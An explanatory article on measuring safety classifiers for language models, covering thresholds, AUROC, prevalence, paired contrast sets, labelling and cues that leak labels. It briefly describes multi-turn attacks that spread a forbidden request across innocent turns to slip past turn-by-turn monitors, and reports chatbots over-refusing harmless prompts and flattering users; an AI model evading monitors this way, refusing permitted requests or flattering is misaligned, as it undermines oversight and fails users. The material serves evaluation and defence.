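# Evaluating safety classifiers on synthetic contrast sets, and the bias from choosing thresholds during development

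## Scores, thresholds and error rates of a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that reads all or part of a conversation between a person and a language model and scores it for a defined harm, such as help with a cyberattack. When the score passes a set value, called the threshold, the classifier flags the conversation, and the language model's operator can block the reply or send the case to a reviewer. Researchers also call these programs guard models, guardrails, monitors or detectors. Developers often test them on a contrast set, a constructed collection of harmful conversations and similar harmless ones, and publish the resulting error rates. Most of these are the same error rates doctors use for diagnostic tests.

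### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier may judge a single message, a single reply or a whole conversation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's early safety classifier, called judging a message prompt classification and judging a reply response classification. A classifier may read more than it judges. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) contains a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, but the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", applies only to the last message. According to *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), most defences against multi-turn attacks work turn by turn in this way. An attacker can exploit that by spreading a forbidden request over many innocent-looking turns, so *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026)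 classifies the whole conversation.

A classifier's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per message or per conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations, if its errors on different messages were independent.

There are three main kinds of classifier. One is the trained text classifier, a model (now usually a language model) fine-tuned on labelled examples. Its score can be calculated from the values it gives the two words it chooses between. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the model's raw values z for "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of its answer and computes exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)), which is between 0 and 1.

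A language model used as a judge is a general model that applies instructions or a written policy to the conversation. It needs no labelled examples to start with, but classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a model of this kind.

An activation probe is a small model that reads the internal signals (activations) of the language model being monitored. The language model already produces these signals when it processes text, so the probe adds little processing time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports an extra 4 milliseconds, compared with 50–90 milliseconds for a separate classifier of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

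Some classifiers return no score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares its probes with a prompted judge that gives only a decision. Qwen3Guard, a family of trained classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, returns one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. Users can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds.

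### Counting the errors

For example, a classifier might flag 180 of 200 harmful conversations and 20 of 200 harmless ones. Each conversation falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table. In the cell names, "positive" means only that the classifier flagged the conversation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless | 20 false positives (FP) | 180 true negatives (TN) |

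The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 180/200 = 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 180/200 = 0.90. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, here 0.10.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 180/200 = 0.90.
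- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 360/400 = 0.90.

The measures all equal 0.90 here by coincidence, because the example uses round numbers. Sensitivity depends only on the top row and specificity only on the bottom row. Precision uses a column, so it mixes the two classes. F1 also mixes them and leaves out the true negatives.

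### Moving the threshold

The confusion table describes the classifier at one threshold. To see what happens at others, suppose that the classifier gives every conversation one of five scores, and that the 400 conversations spread over them like this:

| Score | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 80 |

A threshold of 0.6 flags the top two rows and gives back the 180 and 20 of the example. Other thresholds, with the same classifier and the same conversations, give other error rates:

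| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 192 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 198 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. Medical tests have the same trade-off. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, describe a blood measure for prostate cancer that has 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity at one cutoff, and 72% sensitivity and 57% specificity at a cutoff nearly twice as high.

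The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the two error rates have equal weight, the best threshold in the example is 0.6. Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that almost never fires on ordinary users, so they gave false positives on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. With that weighting, the best threshold in the example is 0.8, where the classifier misses 40% of the harmful inputs.

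The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every threshold. Here it runs from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, through (0.02, 0.60), (0.10, 0.90), (0.30, 0.96) and (0.60, 0.99), to (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate the classes perfectly.

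The same area is also the probability that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The 200 harmful and 200 harmless conversations form 40,000 pairs. The harmful conversation scores higher in 36,480 of them and the two tie in 2,440, so AUROC = (36,480 + 1,220) / 40,000 = 0.9425. This calculation uses no threshold, so all four rows of the table have the same AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent form that is useful for intuition. AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn harmful conversation. That average is 5.75% in the example if ties again count half.

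AUROC therefore measures how well a classifier ranks conversations, and a classifier that ranks them well can still make poor decisions. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.940 for its detector on 364 test conversations, almost the same as in the example. At the threshold used, though, the detector found only 78.6% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe ones.

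*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a far wider gap from tests of several safety classifiers on cases about compliance with written rules, which the classifiers had not learned to detect. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908, so its scores ordered the cases usably, but its F1 was only 0.158 because its threshold was wrong for this material. Resetting the threshold using a small number of labelled cases raised F1 to 0.804.

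A classifier that only answers yes or no has one point on its ROC curve besides the two corners, so its AUROC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If the classifier in the example had reported only its flags at the 0.6 threshold and not its scores, its AUROC would have been 0.90 instead of 0.94, even though it would have flagged the same conversations. Comparing the AUROC of a probe with fine-grained scores to that of a judge with two possible answers therefore puts the judge at a slight disadvantage.

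### Which measures depend on prevalence

Prevalence is the share of harmful conversations in the data, 50% so far. Now add 1,600 harmless conversations of the same mix as the first 200, which brings prevalence down to 10%. At a threshold of 0.6 the classifier still flags a tenth of the harmless ones, but a tenth is now 180 conversations. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and AUROC stays at 0.9425. Precision drops to 180/360 = 0.50 and F1 to 0.64. The general rule, which Monaghan and colleagues give for medical tests, is

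precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

and it implies still lower precision where harm is rare, as it is in most real traffic.

Published precision figures also need correcting for the share of positives in the test set before they are compared. Ozmen and Majumdar trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones in a set where 21.9% had succeeded, and obtained a recall of 0.66–0.69 and a precision of 0.29–0.32. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.6, even though the classifiers would have been no better at telling them apart.

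Average precision also changes with prevalence. It summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity for every threshold. It is the sum, over all thresholds, of the precision at each threshold multiplied by the sensitivity gained since the next higher threshold. The example's classifier has an average precision of 0.92 on the balanced set and 0.63 on the set with 10% harm. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the baseline changes too, because random scores give an average precision equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 in the first set and 0.1 in the second.

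Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots when positives are scarce, because readers of ROC plots then tend to misjudge what a given specificity means. McDermott and colleagues dispute the stronger claim, common in machine learning, that average precision is the better measure for comparing models whenever classes are unbalanced. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is near the top. On this view, the choice of measure should depend on how the classifier will be used. The top of the ranking matters to a team that can review only the fifty highest-scoring conversations a day, but a team that must not miss an attack is concerned with harmful cases that score low, whatever the prevalence. With either measure, a team still needs the error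 rates at the threshold it will use.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are stable only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same. The 1,600 extra conversations did not change specificity only because they had the same mix as the first 200. Specificity would probably have risen if they had been requests for recipes, and fallen if they had been students' questions about computer viruses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* reports measurements of this effect for Google's classifier ShieldGemma. When the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, ShieldGemma's AUROC was 0.99, and it caught 80–95% of harmful prompts at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, its AUROC was 0.76–0.86 and it caught 15–31%.

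### Training, development and test data

Developers of a safety classifier need separate sets of labelled conversations for training, development and testing. They use the training data to set the classifier's weights. They use the development data, which many papers call validation data, to make every other choice, including the threshold, the wording of a judge's prompt and which of several candidate models to use. They score the held-out test set only after the weights and all other choices are final, so that it influences none of them.

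Sadhu and colleagues followed this plan for their probe. They split the labelled pairs in each domain 40/20/20/20, fitted the probe on the first part, chose which layer of the language model to read on the second, set the threshold on the third, and used the fourth once, for the result. They call the second and third parts "held-out" as well as the fourth, which can mislead readers. Those two parts were held out from the fitting, but they count as development data because they were used to choose the layer and the threshold.

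Kramár and colleagues made their test data differ in kind from their development data, to avoid tuning the threshold to the same kind of data on which they would report results. The ordinary harmless prompts in the development set were all unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all coding prompts. The test set also contained very long prompts and jailbreaks (attacks reworded to slip past safeguards), which the development set did not. No prompt appeared in more than one set.

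A published error rate is less informative if the test conversations differ from those the classifier will handle, or if the data used to calculate the rate also influenced the classifier. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an example of the first problem. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of about 1.0 on synthetic test conversations and 0.695 on conversations that people had written.

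The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives its largest model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, but a note explains that the average uses the better of the strict and loose modes on each benchmark. A user has to choose a mode without knowing the labels. Averaging the report's figures for one fixed mode gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both below the 87.0 that the same table lists for a competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Choosing between two thresholds separately for each benchmark, using the reported results, was enough to change which model ranked first.

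## How paired sets of harmful and harmless conversations are built and scored

Contrast sets came into safety testing from research on language understanding, where models often did well on a test without having learned the task. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the problem to the people who write test items. Their habits appear in both the training data and the test data, so a model that learns those habits scores well on both. In one reading-comprehension dataset, for instance, the most common answer to "how many" questions was 2.

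### Small edits that change the label

Gardner and colleagues proposed that experts take items from an existing test set and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. An expert might rewrite a few phrases of a negative film review so that it becomes positive.

They call the original item x the pivot. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ within a distance ε of it, each with its correct label y′:

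{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}.

Despite the name, this is a labelled neighbourhood, not a line between two classes. A contrast set is any sample from the neighbourhood, usually one whose labels differ from the pivot's. Nobody has a good formula for the distance d between two texts, so experts judge which texts are similar. A model shows contrast consistency on a set if it labels every item in the set correctly.

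The researchers did this for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the best of its time on each. Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. A model that classified film reviews scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it was right about both versions of a review 77.8% of the time. A model that checked sentences against pairs of photographs fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it was right about every item in only 30.1% of the sets. The edited items were not simply harder, since the researchers' own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves.

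Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using models, because people who see a model's outputs while editing tend to target that model's particular weaknesses. They also doubted that a program could make the edits, since in most cases it would already need to be able to do the task to know when the label had changed. Language models now write most contrast sets for safety classifiers, so this doubt applies directly to those sets. A contrast set can reveal a model's errors near the original item, but a good result doesn't confirm that the model is right throughout that area, because experts cannot label every neighbour of the item.

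Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety in *XSTest*, which tests whether chat models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. They wrote 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games and definitions of crimes. They then made small edits to turn safe prompts into clearly unsafe ones, for example by changing a question about how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) to one about how to kill a person. Each safe prompt has its own unsafe partner in six of the types, but two safe prompts share a partner in the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, so there are only 200 unsafe prompts.

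A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts, so the test includes unsafe prompts to detect such a model. Llama 2, run with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that put a violent phrase in a harmless context such as a game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. They add that the unsafe prompts serve mainly to validate the findings on the safe ones and are not a full safety test.

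### From a definition of harm to a pair

Each XSTest prompt is a single question, and people wrote all 450 by hand, with some help from GPT-4 in finding examples. A ten-turn conversation takes far longer to write, so developers who need thousands of them use language models. The steps are roughly the same everywhere. Suppose a developer wants to test a classifier that detects help with secretly tracking another person.

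The developer must first define the harm. If the definition doesn't address parents who track a twelve-year-old, the model generating the conversations will treat such cases inconsistently. The definition must also state whether the harm is in the user's request or in the language model's reply. If a user asks for help tracking someone secretly and the model refuses, the conversation is harmful under the first definition but harmless under the second.

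Developers next choose the scenarios, which specify who is asking, for what and in what circumstances. Some start from existing lists of harmful requests. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) used all 1,800 harmful medical requests in an earlier collection, MedSafetyBench. Others work from a taxonomy of harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory in its taxonomy.

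In multi-turn conversations, a language model usually plays the user. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companion chatbots, the simulated user is told which harm to aim for and instructed to apply pressure. The chatbot receives only its character description, the dialogue so far and a fixed prompt to reply, so it cannot adjust its behaviour to the test.

The simulated user can adapt each message to the chatbot's last reply or follow a script. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* uses both methods. An adaptive user can try another approach after a refusal, as a real attacker would, but the harmful conversation and its harmless counterpart may then diverge in ways unrelated to harm. Scripts can give both conversations in a pair the same number of user turns, but a scripted user follows the plan regardless of how the chatbot replies.

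Benign twins vary in how closely they resemble the harmful conversation. In a close twin of the tracking example, the same person would ask how to share locations with a partner who has agreed to it. A more distant twin could be any harmless conversation about phones. HaloGuard's counterparts keep the topic and the dangerous-sounding vocabulary and change only the intent or the framing. The twins in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* share the harmful conversation's scenario and opening, then continue towards a safe goal. CRA-Bench, the test set of *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, matches its twins to the harmful conversations in length and topic.

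It also matters whether both members of a pair come from the same source. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, one pipeline produced both, and in the set made from MedSafetyBench the harmful prompts averaged 123.5 characters and the harmless ones 123.8. The two classes in *SafeDream* (2026) have different authors. It took its harmful conversations from an existing collection of attacks and had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation for each, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns.

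### Labels fixed in advance and labels given afterwards

A developer can label each conversation according to the instruction used to generate it, so that whatever the model wrote when told to write something harmful counts as harmful. This requires no separate labeling step and does not depend on another classifier's output. The label is wrong, however, when the text does not match the instruction. The model may tone down the harm, or the conversation meant to be the harmless one in a pair may contain something harmful.

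Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, labelled their data in this way and then measured how often people agreed with the labels. GPT-4o rewrote single turns of harmless spoken dialogues to contain a given category of harm at one of five severity levels. Five people each listened to 100 of the altered dialogues and 60 of the originals, without knowing the labels. On average they judged 97.2% of the altered dialogues unsafe. All the disagreements were at the two mildest levels, where they judged 90% and 96% unsafe. They also judged 15.3% of the originals unsafe. Ivry and Watanabe suspect that the task made the raters look for harm where there was none, though some of the originals may have been objectionable. Either way, a classifier that judged the dialogues as these raters did would have a specificity of only about 85% against the official labels.

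The alternative is to label each conversation after reading the finished text. This is the only sound method when the harm lies in the chatbot's reply, because the chatbot may have refused. In CompanionSafe, a language model judges each dialogue and has to cite the passages that make it unsafe. The judge's mistakes become errors in the labels, which raise the score of a classifier that makes the same mistakes and lower the score of one that classifies those dialogues correctly.

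To check the labels in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, two people read all 182 test conversations that the automatic process had labelled unsafe. About half of these labels had extra support, because replacing a passage with neutral text and replaying the conversation had made the outcome clearly safer. Both readers agreed that the outcome was unsafe in 84.2% of that group, but in only 41.9% of the group that relied on language models' verdicts alone. Overall, they both confirmed about 64% of the labels. Requiring two people to agree is a strict standard, but the detector's reported sensitivity of 78.6% is a share of all 182 conversations, including those that the readers did not both confirm as unsafe.

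Automatic labels can also change which conversations remain in the set. *SafeDream* checked every turn of its harmless conversations with three classifiers, and GPT-4o rewrote any conversation in which at least one of them flagged a turn. This removes twins that are really harmful, but it also removes harmless conversations that existing classifiers mistake for harmful ones, which are the most important cases for testing specificity. A new classifier that resembles one of the three will probably have fewer false positives on this set than on one labelled by people.

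Checking by hand helps with either method, but people usually check only a sample. Ivry and Watanabe's raters heard 100 altered dialogues from a set of 24,000. Checking such a sample can give the overall rate of wrong labels, but it leaves nearly all of them uncorrected.

### Changing one turn, the user or a real message

Ivry and Watanabe's set has the most closely matched pairs. They took 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time. Each turn has 40 variants, one for each combination of eight harm categories and five severity levels, which makes 24,000 variants in total. Because only one turn differs from the original, any change in a classifier's score must come from that turn. The new turns were produced by a speech synthesiser, so the researchers also resynthesised harmless turns with the same words to check whether synthesis itself affected the scores.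 It moved them by no more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and towards "safe". The main limitation is that all the variants come from the same 100 dialogues, which were themselves synthetic. The researchers rightly resampled whole dialogues rather than single variants when calculating their confidence intervals.

They define "sensitivity" and "specificity" in their own way. The models they test give every dialogue a safety score, where 1 is the safest. To calculate sensitivity, they subtract the mean score at each level of severity from the mean score of the harmless dialogues, and report the smallest of the five differences. Llama's best value, 0.457, means that its average score at every level of severity was at least 0.457 below the harmless average, not that it caught 46% of the harmful dialogues.

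Their specificity is the share of the ten possible pairs of severity levels that the average scores put in the right order. The harmless dialogues don't affect it, because their mean cancels out of every comparison. A model could therefore have a specificity of 1 in this sense and still flag every harmless dialogue. When Qwen2-Audio read transcripts, it had a specificity of 1 because it put all five levels in the right order. But its sensitivity was −0.015, even with the prompt chosen to maximise sensitivity, so at one or more levels it scored harmful dialogues as slightly safer, on average, than harmless ones.

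In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated user instead of a turn in the conversation. Their system, SIM-VAIL, created 30 users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations. As a control, a simulated user in good mental health approached the same chatbots with the same six aims and drew less worrying replies.

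Comparing the vulnerable users with the control users shows whether the vulnerability makes a difference, but the type of user does not determine whether a conversation is harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour with the vulnerable users, where 1 means none, so almost all of those conversations would belong in the harmless class. SIM-VAIL therefore scores each conversation from 1 to 10 after it ends, and anyone testing a classifier on them would have to choose a cutoff. The paired conversations also match only loosely, because each develops differently after the opening.

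Two checks on SIM-VAIL's automatic judge show how much easier it can be to score replies written for a test than replies from actual conversations. In one check, the researchers told the chatbot Grok 4 to write replies that deserved a score of 1 or 10 on a given scale, and the judge separated the two groups with a median AUROC of 0.98. In the other, 27 doctors rated replies from the actual conversations. Their ratings of concerning behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between doctors, so the judge agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed among themselves. The 0.98 comes from replies written to be extreme, so it doesn't measure how well the judge scores replies in between.

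In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched real messages to ChatGPT for ones that lead chatbots into unhealthy social behaviour, such as flattery or hiding that they are machines. They filtered 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, using three increasingly strong language models and a final clean-up, which left 322. To get more, they had a language model rewrite messages that had met only some of the criteria to make them more likely to provoke the behaviour. They kept a rewrite only if a chatbot misbehaved in response, the text remained close to its source, and a judge did not rank it as the least human of four messages. This added 647 messages.

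The labels again came after the messages. Three chatbots answered every message, and any rule that at least one of them broke became a check for testing other chatbots. The set therefore has no harmless half. It could still supply pairs for a classifier that judges replies, because some chatbots answer a message well and others answer the same message badly. Grok 4.7 broke the rule in 13.8% of the checks, while the open-weight models did so in around 60%.

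Rewriting keeps much, but not all, of the character of real messages. Casual small talk made up 47.8% of the real messages, while the largest group of rewrites, at 45.7%, was about personal development. The 26 chatbots ranked similarly on the real and rewritten messages (correlation 0.92), although some violation rates differed by 7 to 9 points. Huang and colleagues also showed seven people a real and a rewritten message side by side and asked which was real. They were right 29% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that people could not tell the two apart, but unless the shortfall is due to chance, the annotators noticed a difference and misread it, and a classifier could learn to use that difference.

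### Ranking a pair and labelling it

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC can be calculated on a paired set without using the pairing. The pairs allow two more measures. The ranking rate R is the share of pairs in which the harmful conversation scores higher than the harmless one. The labelling rate L is the share in which the classifier flags only the harmful conversation. L is the same as contrast consistency for sets of two.

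Barrios and Barrios (2026) studied the gap between these two rates in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, using what they call the Spot-Stop decomposition. A model spots a pair when it ranks the two members correctly, and stops the pair when it labels both correctly. Their benchmarks combine images with text, but the rates are calculated the same way for conversations. In one pair, a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains, and the picture shows either a rail yard seen from above or someone standing on the track.

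Take four pairs and a classifier that flags every score above 0.65:

| Pair | Harmless member | Harmful member | Ranked correctly | Both labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Here R = 1 and L = 0.5. Some gap is expected because ranking a pair correctly takes one comparison, while labelling it correctly takes two decisions. Random scores would give R = 0.5 and, with the threshold at the median, L = 0.25. Barrios and Barrios therefore compare the observed gap with the average gap when the labels within each pair are swapped at random. In the example, R would then average 0.5. Only pairs 3 and 4 have exactly one flagged member, and each would be labelled correctly half the time, so L would average 0.25. The expected gap is 0.25, and the observed gap of 0.5 exceeds it by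 0.25.

This excess always equals R − A, where A is ordinary accuracy over all members of the pairs. To see why, let W be the share of pairs in which both labels are wrong. Accuracy is then 1/2 + (L − W)/2, and the expected gap under swapping is 1/2 − (L + W)/2. Subtracting the expected gap from R − L leaves R − A. In the example, the classifier correctly labels two of the four harmful members and all four harmless ones, so A = 6/8 = 0.75 and R − A = 0.25.

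The excess then splits into three parts:

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUROC − A*) + (R − AUROC),

where A* is the accuracy at the best threshold that all the pairs could share.

A* − A is the accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold. Lowering the threshold in the example from 0.65 to 0.55 catches the harmful conversation in pair 2 without flagging any harmless ones. Accuracy rises from 6/8 to 7/8, so A* − A is 0.125.

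The overlap part, AUROC − A*, is the accuracy lost even at the best threshold because some harmless cases score as high as harmful ones. In the example, the harmful case scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible combinations of a harmful and a harmless case, so AUROC is 0.875, the same as A*. The overlap part is therefore zero, which is a peculiarity of such a small example. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the overlap part is AUROC − Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 8 points for any AUROC between 0.77 and 0.90.

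R − AUROC, here 0.125, measures how much better the classifier ranks harmful cases above harmless ones within the pairs than across all possible pairings. If harmful and harmless cases were matched at random, R would on average equal AUROC. No shared threshold can make use of the better ranking within pairs. For example, a threshold low enough to flag the harmful member of pair 1, which means below 0.3, would also flag the harmless members of pairs 2 and 3.

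### What the decomposition found in fourteen models

Barrios and Barrios applied this to fourteen open models with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters. These were general models instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", not trained safety classifiers. The score was the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe", and the threshold was 50%. On the 600 pairs of the benchmark MSSBench chat, R was higher than A for all fourteen models. Twelve passed a first test, that the 95% confidence interval for the difference was above zero. Ten also passed a second, that the difference was larger than the normal-distribution formula predicts from the model's AUROC. On two other benchmarks, VSCBench and HoliSafe, thirteen models passed both tests. The result was weaker on ASIMOV, a benchmark for robots, where nine passed the first test and four the second.

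The models with the highest AUROC on MSSBench chat divide up as follows, in per cent and percentage points, with the worked example for comparison (the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding):

| | R | A | A* | AUROC | Threshold part | Overlap part | Within-pair part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 75 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 88.0 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
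| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 89.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Qwen3.5-2B ranked 88% of the pairs correctly but labelled both members correctly in only 40%. The gap was wider for Janus-Pro-1B, which ranked 76.7% of pairs correctly but labelled only 2.2% fully correctly, because it gave both members of nearly every pair the same label. The images in MSSBench chat also differ in size between the classes, but when the researchers resized them all to match, the AUROC of the two models in the table barely changed and R remained above A.

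Judging by the table, a better threshold could remove 51% of the excess for Qwen3.5-2B and 37% for LFM2.5-VL-3B, but A* uses the best threshold for the same cases it is calculated on. When Barrios and Barrios chose the threshold on half of the data and applied it to the other half, it removed between 32% and 45% of the excess for the two models. Most of the remaining excess was overlap, which only better scores can reduce.

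They also tried to set the threshold without labels, by flagging every case that scored above its batch's average. This recovered 77% and 99% of the threshold part for the two models in the table, but only because about half of the cases were unsafe, as in most paired sets. On MSSBench chat, the median model among those with an AUROC above 0.70 recovered 31% of the threshold part in batches with 10% unsafe cases, compared with 66% in balanced batches. In batches where every case was unsafe, a combination of the two models missed about half of them, because some scores always fall below the average.

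The order of scores within a pair is informative, but using it requires another example to compare with. VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe pictures for every request. Subtracting the average score of a request's six pictures from each picture's score raised the mean AUROC of the fourteen models from 0.749 to 0.834. Doing the same with pictures from unrelated requests gave only 0.765. The models evidently scored some situations higher than others, whether or not the picture was dangerous. A safety classifier may do the same with topics, for instance by scoring all conversations about malware higher than all conversations about cooking. In use, it sees one conversation at a time, so it has no matched conversation to correct for the topic.

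With enough variation of this kind, a classifier can rank every pair correctly and still do little better than chance at any single threshold. Suppose four pairs have the scores (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8), with the harmless member first in each. R is 1, but the best shared threshold classifies only five of the eight conversations correctly. With n pairs in this pattern, the best possible accuracy is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 50.5% for 100 pairs.

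## Features that give away the label

A paired set tests for harm only if nothing else distinguishes the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. The process that makes the set usually leaves other differences, called label cues, which predict the label without being the harm itself. A language model told to write an attack may produce longer conversations than one told to write a harmless chat, its attackers may never say "please", and the topics may differ. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that its harmless conversations, which Gemini wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel, were easy to separate from attacks because they were clean and short.

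Small differences between the classes are enough to give away the label. Suppose that harmful conversations average 900 words and harmless ones 700, and that lengths in both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 words. Word count alone then has an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The sum of three independent cues of this strength would have an AUROC of Φ(√3/√2) = 0.89.

The collection a text comes from can also give away its label. *SafeThinker* (2026) trains its classifier on 6,000 harmless items from Dolly and OpenAssistant, which contain ordinary instructions and chats, and 4,950 harmful requests from LLM-LAT. Each collection has only one label, so a classifier could learn to recognise the collections instead of the harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested for this effect in a classifier that detects malicious prompts from a language model's activations. Most of the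 classifier's weight vector lay outside the directions that predict which dataset a prompt comes from, but about 9% lay within them, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

### Cues and features of the harm

One way to tell whether a feature is a cue or part of the harm is to imagine changing only that feature. Two extra turns of small talk don't make a harmless conversation harmful, so the number of turns is a cue. In the tracking example, removing the partner's consent changes the correct label, so the lack of consent is part of the harm.

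Some cues also predict harm in real traffic. For example, long conversations may be harmful more often than short ones because some attackers spread a request over many turns. A classifier could reasonably use conversation length, but an attacker can shorten the conversation, and length is unlikely to predict harm as strongly in real traffic as in a constructed set. The developer needs to know how much of the result depends on length.

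Barrios and Barrios distinguish leakage through a benchmark's files from cues that come from its design. In HoliSafe, one of the image-and-text benchmarks they studied, both members of a pair share the same picture, so only the request can separate them. With the picture removed, the best model still had an AUROC of 0.914, and seven of the fourteen models ranked cases better than they did with it. A request that names a danger is a legitimate part of the task, but a score based on it doesn't show whether a model understands pictures. Conversations can have the same problem if the harmful member of each pair contains an openly forbidden request. A classifier is right to flag that request, but the result doesn't show that it could follow a request spread over several turns.

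### CoSafe, where counting turns is enough

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes an extreme case in CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations. The 750 positive conversations are gradually escalating attacks with three user turns each, while the 1,050 negative conversations have one user turn each. A classifier that only counts turns therefore has an AUROC of 1.0 and no false positives.

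Many of the negatives are direct attacks made in a single message, so the label records whether an attack is gradual, not whether the conversation is harmful. A better detector of harm can therefore get a worse result on this set. GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole conversation, had an AUROC of only 0.659, presumably because it rated many of the direct attacks as harmful too.

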